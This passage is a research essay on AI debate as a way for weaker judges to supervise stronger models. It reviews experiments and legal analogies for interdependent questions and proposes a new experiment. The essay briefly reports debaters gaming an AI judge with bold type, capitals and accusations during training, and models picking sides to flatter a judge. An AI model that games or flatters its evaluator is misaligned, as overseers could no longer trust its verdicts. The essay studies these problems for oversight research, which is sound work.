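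The debaters may have helped mainly by supplying evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which also used stories, judges scored 84 per cent after debates between people and 74 per cent after advice from one person. When AIs took the speakers' place, judges scored 78 per cent after debates and 80 per cent after advice. One reason for the difference was that the AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did.

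Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on 128 questions from each of nine sets, using only AI judges. For three sets, they hid an article from the judge. For the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, they hid nothing. Debate beat the single adviser on all nine. On the sets with a hidden article, debate also beat a judge answering alone, but not a judge who could read the article. On the other sets, it had little or no advantage over the judge alone. They warned that the adviser was probably a weak comparison, since it defended the wrong answer half the time.

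Later work explains some of this unevenness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of strong and weak models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in a grid. The strong model solved a problem, a second copy of it said whether it agreed with the solution, and the weak model, which could see everything, judged whether the solution was right. In three pairings, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over a single adviser, on a measure that counts right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just noting it. One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing.

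Extra rounds may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes models that learn from an AI judge's verdicts on mathematical problems. With a weaker judge, letting the first debater reply to criticism restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The first debater also began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent in its reply.

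The parts of a program depend on one another, as the girders of a bridge do, so Elasky's experiment is closer to a polycentric problem than the story questions are. But the judge only had to decide whether a finished program worked, and one input on which it fails is enough to show that it doesn't. The judge didn't have to decide whether a better program existed, which was the kind of question that made the head teacher's timetable hard.

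### Controversial claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already held strong opinions. The researchers recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. They assessed 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical masks. Two debaters with access to scientific sources argued opposite sides of a claim, and the judge could question both.

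Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate was especially good at protecting judges who had started out right. Among mainstream judges, 8.6 per cent of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9 per cent of adviser sessions. Sceptical judges also did better with debate, but their 4.7-point advantage over the adviser group could have been due to chance.

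The public disagreed about the claims, but experts had checked each one against journal articles, and the researchers removed claims whose truth was likely to change over time. The study therefore shows that debate can help people with strong opinions recognize an established fact, but the researchers did not ask them what a government should have done about masks.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, including mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people, led about half of them to start with a false general belief, and gave each person only one case. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so debate mostly corrected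 mistakes and then raised accuracy slightly above chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised the score from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but all three small open models got worse when they judged without an assigned belief. Researchers often use AI judges because they are cheap, but these results suggest they are a poor guide to what people would do.

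In one condition, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one question helped judges answer a related one. A judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then answer a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after, a result the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Even a clear improvement would not have shown that debate works for interdependent questions. Learning one answer helps with the other because both follow from the fact that supersonic airliners once flew, but the right answer about the crash stays the same whatever the judge decides about the policy.

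### Questions without an answer key

When questions have no right answer, researchers must measure something other than accuracy. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree. One asks whether doctors should take bone marrow from one patient, leaving him paralysed, to save others from paralysis. Another asks whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Two copies of a model argued the two sides of each question for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

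The study counted how often the models declared a tie instead of taking a side. On most kinds of question, including moral dilemmas and political controversies, they were less likely to stay neutral after a debate than when they answered directly. Replacing the debaters with other models barely changed how often a given judge declared a tie, so the judge's own leanings seem to have mattered more than the arguments. But more ties would not necessarily be better. Radharapu and colleagues accept that some questions without a consensus still call for a firm answer, and the doctors still have to decide about the marrow.

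*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had three models debate 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models debated both in pairs and all together. The study examined which values they invoked, whether they eventually agreed, and how the order of speaking affected who got the blame. These findings are useful for judging a debate procedure, since a verdict that depends on who spoke last is hard to trust, but they don't show which verdict was better.

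Another experiment is relevant to the 2018 rule that lets debaters choose their own side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions, then let them choose a side before a judge whose described character conflicted with those opinions. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge. They were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinions, although their arguments against those opinions were rated better in direct comparisons. If a debater flatters the judge on a question of fact, an opponent can use evidence to counter it, but there may be no such evidence on a question of taste.

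Some researchers have tested debate on value questions by assigning them correct answers. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) scored models' cultural judgements for accuracy, and debates with an AI judge beat single models in 20 of 21 settings. This replaces the question of what people ought to do with the easier question of what a particular culture accepts.

None of these questions has interacting parts. Like Ruth's lie about the watch, each asks for one verdict.

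### Forecasts, puzzles and hospital beds

Some experiments use harder structures, but without a judge who picks a winner. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of three models discussed forecasts of real events. Discussion didn't help groups of identical models, but it seemed to help groups of different models a little. Such forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but events can't show how a rejected policy would have turned out.

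*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used logic puzzles about groups of knights, who tell the truth, knaves, who lie, and spies, who may do either. These puzzles have interacting parts, because the solver can't classify one character without considering the others. The models criticised and revised one another's answers, and groups that engaged better with the reasoning corrected more mistakes. But each puzzle has one solution, which anybody can check against the clues, and the solver works out the characters' roles rather than choosing them.

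Of the questions tested, a hospital triage task comes closest to being polycentric. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran 600 debates in which two models argued over how to divide a limited supply of intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and operating slots among eight patients. Over three rounds, each model proposed a complete allocation, defended it and criticised the other's. One model followed an ethical theory, such as putting the worst-off patient first. The other had either no special instructions or orders to favour certain groups, for example by race or age.

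Chaki and colleagues scored the allocations on six measures, one for each ethical theory. When the model told to put the worst-off first faced an opponent without special instructions, its final allocations met about 67 per cent of the worst-off patient's needs on average, compared with 37 per cent for its opponent's. Against a biased opponent, the figures were 59 and 6 per cent. Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness can emerge from the exchange. But each model finished with its own allocation, and nobody had to choose between them, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a judge could have done so.

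Chaki and colleagues chose the task because different ethical theories favour different allocations, which makes it a clash of values rather than a case of interdependence. Their scoring also removes much of the interdependence. It counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so giving everyone a little nursing and a small dose meets every need for nurses and drugs. It also gives credit for a ventilator even if the patient has no bed, though a patient in intensive care may need both together. Their sample group has enough ventilators and operating slots for everybody who needs one, so the only competition left is between five patients for three beds. On the three measures that add up the patients' scores, an arbitrator could rank the five and give beds to the top three. The other three measures, such as the share of needs met for the worst-off patient, do depend on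 all the patients at once.

### What the experiments have covered

| Study | Type of question | Options | Known answer? | Interacting parts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Facts in a hidden story | 2 | Yes | No | People: 88% with debate, 78% with an adviser, 60% with neither |
| Kenton and colleagues | Reading, mathematics, logic, science | 2 | Yes | Not in the verdict | Debate beat an adviser on all nine sets; mixed against the judge alone |
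| Elasky and colleagues | Whether a program or puzzle solution is right | 2 | Yes | In the solution, not the verdict | Debate beat an adviser in three of five pairings |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 2 | Yes | No | 63% to 70% with debate; 61% to 60% with an adviser |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 2 | Yes | No | People: 41% to 58% with debate; 51% to 49% with an adviser |
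| Radharapu and colleagues | Morals, politics, taste | 2, or a tie | No | No | Mostly fewer neutral verdicts than without debate |
| *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* | Forecasts | A probability | Later | Not studied | No judge; tentative gain with different models |
| *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* | Logic puzzles | Many | Yes | Yes, through the clues | No judge; better engagement, more corrections |
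| Chaki and colleagues | Hospital triage | Very many | Six competing scores | Partly | No judge; bias moderated, not removed |

The classification of interacting parts is inferred from the experiments' designs. The results in the table support the claim that debate often helps a judge answer a two-way question with a known answer, and that it usually helps more than an adviser who may be defending a falsehood. They don't support any claim about polycentric questions, because every judge who chose a winner was deciding a single two-way choice, and the problems with interacting parts had no judge choosing the winner. No published experiment seems to have asked a judge to settle a polycentric question by listening to a debate.

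### An experiment that would test interdependence

A suitable experiment could use the museums again, with twenty paintings and invented values. A table would list each museum's value for each painting and its bonus for every pair it might own, 420 figures in all. A computer can total the value of all 184,756 equal divisions in moments, so the experimenters would know the best one. Only the debaters would see the table. As in Khan's experiment, they could quote from it and a tool would confirm each quotation, but the judge would see at most forty figures, too few to calculate the total value of any division.

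The experimenters would vary the strength of the interaction by multiplying all the bonuses by the same number, starting from zero. With no bonuses, the judge could rank the paintings by how much more the Metropolitan values each one than the Gallery does, and give the Metropolitan the top ten. As the bonuses grew, this method would do worse and worse.

One group of judges would hear two debaters, one defending the best division of the paintings and the other defending a rival division. A second group would hear a single adviser defend one of those divisions, chosen by a coin toss. A third group would hear debates about one painting at a time and rule on each, which is the courtroom procedure Fuller thought would fail. This third group would show whether any difficulty comes from debate itself or from arguing over separate parts.

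Some divisions are only slightly worse than the best, so the score should have degrees, perhaps running from 0 for the average division to 100 for the best. In the four-painting example, the average total is about 21.3, so the stable division worth 26 would score 54. Giving each painting to the museum that values it more would score minus 15, which is worse than drawing lots. In the new experiment, the rival division would always score about 50, whatever the size of the bonuses. Otherwise, a change in the judges' accuracy might only mean that the two divisions' scores had moved closer together. Among the possible rivals, the experimenters would pick whichever looked best painting by painting.

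If debate kept its lead over the adviser as the bonuses grew, interdependence alone would not be enough to make debate fail. If the lead disappeared, Fuller's doubts would apply to machines as well as to lawyers, even when the debaters agreed on every figure and every quotation had been checked. Neither result would show whether debaters could find the best division themselves, because the experimenters choose the divisions. A later run could let the debaters propose their own.

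The experiment would take a manageable amount of judging time. Testing five bonus strengths in three groups, with 448 sessions for each combination (the number Rahman used for each procedure), would require 6,720 sessions. At Rahman's average of eleven minutes per session, that is about 1,230 hours of judging. Khan's study with human judges took more than a thousand hours.

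## Changing the question or the procedure

Even if the experiment with twenty paintings showed that debate loses its lead as the bonuses grow, developers could still use debate by changing what the judge decides or how. Lawyers have long done both, and five of their methods have fairly close equivalents in AI debate. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, so the pairings below are inferences.

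### Settling the rules before the cases

Lawmakers can solve most of a polycentric problem before anybody goes to court. Henderson gives the example of someone who uses force to defend her home. If the law requires only that she act "reasonably", the court has to weigh everything about the incident together. But over time, courts may hold that she acted reasonably if the attacker seemed to threaten deadly force, she believed that he did, and she used no more force than seemed necessary. Lawyers can argue these points one at a time, and a finding about how hard she hit him won't reopen the question of what she believed.

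A formula can do the same job. In the early 2000s Americans began to object that the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair, for instance to older people. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), public consultations led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took twenty years, but once the weights are fixed, nobody has to argue over who deserves a particular kidney.

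In AI, the equivalent is a written specification that people argue over before the model answers anyone. Suppose the psychiatric clinic decides that its model will discuss a patient only with callers who give a password the patient has chosen, and will tell everyone else that it can't say whether anybody is a patient. Two debaters can then argue about a single call, such as one from a sister who gets the password almost right. Whoever wrote the rule has already weighed missing daughters against violent husbands, so the judge doesn't have to do so on every call.

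The polycentric work therefore moves to the people who write the rule. This is a gain, because they can consider all the calls together and consult patients, while a judge who hears about one sister can't. Henderson thinks that only one person, or a few like-minded people, can solve a highly polycentric problem, since it takes a leap of judgement that brings all the parts together. He adds that Congress is too large to do this and leaves the drafting of laws to individuals and small groups. If he is right, a small team at an AI company may be best placed to write a good specification, which is a reason for concern on the fairness reading. The kidney consultations suggest that a wider public can take part, but few developers would accept a process that takes twenty years.

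Judges will also have to apply the rule to calls its drafters never imagined. Caputo quotes Hart, who said that people who make rules for the future have "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Suppose an anaesthetist without a password rings about an unconscious man who may be taking a drug that reacts badly with the anaesthetic. The man may die if the judge applies the rule strictly, but a judge who makes an exception for doctors has to consider everybody who might pretend to be one.

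A vaguer rule avoids this difficulty but settles less. If the specification told the model only to be discreet and humane, the developer would have a policy, but the debaters would have to argue the whole problem again in every debate.

### Comparing complete packages

Product liability law offers a way to judge an interdependent design without creating one. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the law that many courts follow. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* quotes its 1998 summary of product liability law. Under that summary, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have removed or lessened dangers the maker could foresee, and the product is not reasonably safe without that change.

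A driver burned by a leaking fuel tank therefore can't usually win by showing only that the car was dangerous. Her lawyers have to describe an alternative design, perhaps the same model with the tank further forward and a smaller boot. The manufacturer can reply that the change would make the car heavier or harder to steer. The tank, weight and handling still affect one another, but all three are fixed within each design, and the court has only two designs to compare. In Henderson's account, the court asks whether the alternative is a marginal improvement on what the defendant did, and doesn't have to decide what would be reasonable all things considered.

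Henderson helped write the test as one of the two reporters, or lead drafters, of the 1998 summary. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski say that most American courts already took this position, and that the main rival test, based on what an ordinary consumer would expect, can't work on its own. The law firm Bradley (2014) quotes one critic who accused the institute of "reporter bias and improper influence", and another who thought the requirement went against the basic policies of product liability law.

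Their anger is easier to understand from the injured driver's position. She may have to pay engineers to design a car before she can win a case about her own. Courts also generally refuse to consider an argument that a whole category of product is too dangerous to sell. Comparing two packages shows which one is better, even if both are bad.

Turning a polycentric question into a yes-or-no question is not enough by itself. In 1973 the United States Supreme Court upheld Texas's school funding system. Henderson reads the opinion as recognising that the judges could not say whether the system was acceptable without solving the state's planning problem themselves.

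Final-offer arbitration settles negotiations by choosing between packages. In American baseball, a player and his club each name a salary, and the arbitrators must pick one of the two figures unchanged. This is meant to discourage extreme demands. Arbitrators who can award any figure may settle halfway between the two, which rewards a player for asking for twice what he expects. If they have to pick one of the two, they will probably prefer the less extreme figure.

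Some American states have used the method for police and firefighters' contracts, which cover many issues. Some have had the arbitrator pick one side's whole contract, while others have had the arbitrator choose between the two offers on each issue. This difference matters a great deal for a polycentric problem. In the four-painting example, suppose M's lawyers miss the best division and propose the one worth 26, in which M gets A and B, while G's lawyers propose the one worth 30, in which G gets A and B. An arbitrator who compares whole divisions will choose G's proposal. One who decides painting by painting will give each painting to the museum that values it more, siding with M's lawyers on A and D and with G's lawyers on B and C. M then gets A and C, and the division is worth 20, less than either proposal.

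BlueDot's example, in which two models each defend a growth strategy for a business, is a debate between complete packages. Its weak point is how the two plans are chosen. If the debaters choose their own, each has a reason to find a plan that beats its opponent's. But the winning plan is the one the judge prefers, which may not be the best available, and if both debaters are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same better plan.

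A developer who picks the two plans has a good deal of influence over the result, and with some judges complete control. For example, if a judge prefers the clinic's policy A to B, B to C, and C to A, the developer can make any of the three win by choosing which policy to pair it with.

Developers could limit this influence by inviting plans from several different models and from people the result will affect. They could also let a debater introduce a new plan after seeing the first two. Comparing every pair would take three debates for three plans and 45 for ten. If the verdicts formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, the developers could report the cycle instead of a winner.

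### Dividing and choosing

The brothers' rule, which Fuller thought a judge might fall back on, reaches the best total of 30 in the four-painting example if M puts A and B in one pile and C and D in the other. M can find this split without knowing anything about G's tastes, because it guarantees M at least 13 whichever pile G takes, while the other two ways of pairing the paintings guarantee only 9 and 8.

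The rule needs no judge or agreed figures, and neither museum has to prove what a pair of paintings is worth to it. With twenty paintings, M would have 92,378 ways of making two piles of ten, while G would only have to compare two piles. The interdependent work therefore goes to M, which will suffer if it does that work badly.

That museum can also exploit its position. If M knows that G would give up almost anything for one particular painting, and the piles need not be the same size, M can put that painting alone in one pile and everything else in the other. The rule also protects only the two participants, not visitors who would like to see the whole collection in one building.

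AI debaters don't want paintings, so they need something else to divide under the rule. Prover-estimator debate already resembles this rule, because Bob's safest estimate is one that gives Alice little to gain by calling it too high or too low. Debaters could also apply it to a disputed value. Alice might propose how many mothers learning nothing should outweigh one violent husband finding his wife, and Bob would choose whether to argue that her figure is too high or too low.

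This would produce an explicit number that other people could criticise, which most policies lack. But Alice's safest number is whatever the judge already believes, so the method does nothing to correct a judge who undervalues frightened patients. The method fits better when AI systems act for people with their own interests. For example, if two research teams share a laboratory's computers, one team's system could divide the week into two bundles of machines and hours, and the other team's system could choose a bundle.

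### Giving more people a voice

In tripartite arbitration, the union and the company each name one arbitrator, and a neutral person chairs. The two partisan members know the factory and are in the room when the chairman drafts the award. The union's member can warn him that a raise for the welders will upset the crane drivers unless they get one too. This suits a polycentric problem because the members respond to a complete draft instead of arguing about one job at a time.

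Fuller had doubts about the arrangement and preferred a single arbitrator with two non-voting advisers. A chairman who needs a second vote may have to bargain for it, and the award is then a compromise that looks like a judgment. The bargaining also happens in private, so the lawyers who argued the case can't respond to it.

The corresponding form of AI debate gives each affected group its own debater. At the clinic, one could speak for patients who are hiding from relatives, another for worried families, and another for the staff. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, partly because existing AI mediators save organisers time but still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

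More debaters would probably notice more of a plan's effects, but they would also weaken the theory behind debate, which relies on a zero-sum contest between two. With three debaters, two can combine against the third. The debaters for the families and the staff might both support a policy that is kind to callers and quick to apply but leaves the patients worse off. The judge would also have to compare the groups' losses, which is the hardest part of the problem.

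Changing the plan may also change the list of groups, as when the exception for emergencies gave ambulance crews an interest in the clinic's rules. Debate can handle this better than a court because adding another debater is easy. But somebody would still have to notice the new group, and the existing debaters may have reason not to mention it.

A debater that speaks for patients without consulting any of them does not give them a hearing, and it may be wrong about what they want. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who naturally write in non-standard English or another language. It suggests showing participants what the system thinks they prefer, so they can correct it. The same precaution would make sense for debaters that speak for patients.

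### Bargaining with an AI mediator

Fuller proposed taking polycentric problems out of adjudication and handling them through managerial direction or contract. AI systems can help with either, and some researchers have tested them as mediators.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the procedure took about fifteen minutes:

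1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system holds a simulated election and shows the members the leading statements.
3. The members rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members rank those.

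To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator, with a generous bonus for every statement that beat the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) misreports the 56 per cent as the share of participants who preferred the machine. The human mediators were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but group members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

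The procedure also changed some minds. In the first of three main samples, the proportion of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change. Groups that preferred a human mediator's statement converged to a similar extent, so mediation itself may matter more than whether a human or a machine does it.

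Minority members made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 per cent and the revised statements 36 per cent, so the criticisms had some effect.

These results on finding agreement are encouraging, but the questions were not polycentric. Each group considered one proposition at a time. Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Its nine topics included the retirement age, the minimum wage, climate change and free childcare. Several of these compete for the same public money, but the groups discussed them separately and nobody had to fit the answers into one budget.

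A statement that everyone endorses may also leave the decision open. All the members of a group might agree that the clinic's model should protect patients' privacy while helping families in genuine emergencies, and still not know what it should tell a mother who is looking for her daughter. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In the 2026 follow-up, the researchers worry that very large groups might get short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, combining the groups' statements in stages, and perhaps using AI debate to check the results. Each group would still consider the whole question, so this at least avoids the mistake of settling one painting at a time.

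Others object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticises the system for giving humans a secondary role. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood how it worked and took it to be objective.

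No independent replication seems to have appeared. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports a related experiment that is closer to bargaining. In 164 simulated disputes, a person played an online seller and the language model GPT-4o played a dissatisfied buyer. They had to settle a refund, the bad reviews they had given each other, and who should apologise. The two sides failed to agree in 47.3 per cent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58.0 per cent with an untrained human mediator and 54.2 per cent with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

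The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. When the buyer and seller cared most about different things, the AI seemed to help them reach better combined results than the human mediators, though the evidence fell just short of the usual statistical standard. Fuller wanted mediators to encourage this kind of trade. But Hale and Gratch scored each deal by adding up the points for each issue, with nothing like the bonuses in the four-painting example, so the experiment didn't test bargaining over interdependent parts.

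### Debate as advice

The other way to leave the courtroom form is to let somebody with authority over the whole problem decide, using the debate only as advice. The clinic's director could hear two debaters defend complete policies and take a part from each. She could also call the ambulance service, try the result for a month, and change her mind. This is close to Eisenberg's consultative process, in which an official must listen and reply but may decide on grounds that nobody raised.

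Her freedom also makes the debate less useful as a safeguard, because she may ignore a sound argument. Or she may adopt whatever the winning debater proposed, in which case the judge of the debate has made the decision and she has only approved it. As a check, she could write down her preferred policy and her reasons before the debate, then explain afterwards what had changed.

Debate as advice can't replace debate as a training method, because training may need many thousands of verdicts and no director could take real responsibility for each. Developers could still have people decide the few policies that govern many answers, then train the model on debates about how those policies apply.

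### What each device does for accuracy and fairness

The five devices remove different difficulties. The table treats fairness as a matter of what happens to people outside the debate.

| Device | Form of AI debate | Accuracy | Fairness | Who does the interdependent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Debates about single answers under a written specification | Good for cases the authors foresaw | Depends on who helps write the rules | The authors |
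| Complete packages | Debate between two whole plans | Good if one of the plans is good and the judge can compare them | None by itself | Whoever proposes the plans, then the judge |
| Divide and choose | One debater proposes a figure, the other picks a side | Good for dividing things; limited by the judge when values are in dispute | Good for the two who take part | The divider |
| More voices | One debater for each affected group | Brings out effects that others miss | Good if the groups can instruct and correct their debaters | The judge |
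| Leaving the form | Debate as advice to negotiators or an official | Depends on the people who decide | Good for people with real bargaining power or a right to a reply | The negotiators or the official |

Comparing packages most directly addresses the accuracy reading, because the packages stay the same throughout the debate, but it does nothing for patients who were never asked. Including more voices and allowing bargaining do more for fairness, but a group can hear everybody and still choose a poor plan, especially if it takes the issues one at a time.

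Any of the devices can hide the hard choice if people stop asking who made it. The risk is greatest with a vague specification or a statement written to win everyone's approval, because both can look like decisions. A simple test that would catch many of these cases is to give the text to two people who didn't write it, describe twenty phone calls, and ask each what the model should say. If they often disagree, the policy is still undecided, and the model or its judges will decide it one call at a time.

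The devices also work together. Patients, relatives and staff could each instruct a debater and help to draft complete policies. Debates would compare the policies in pairs, and the director would choose one and publish the best policy she had rejected. Debates about single calls would then apply the chosen policy. Most of this work would come when the clinic adopts the policy, and again whenever a call like the anaesthetist's shows that the policy needs to change.
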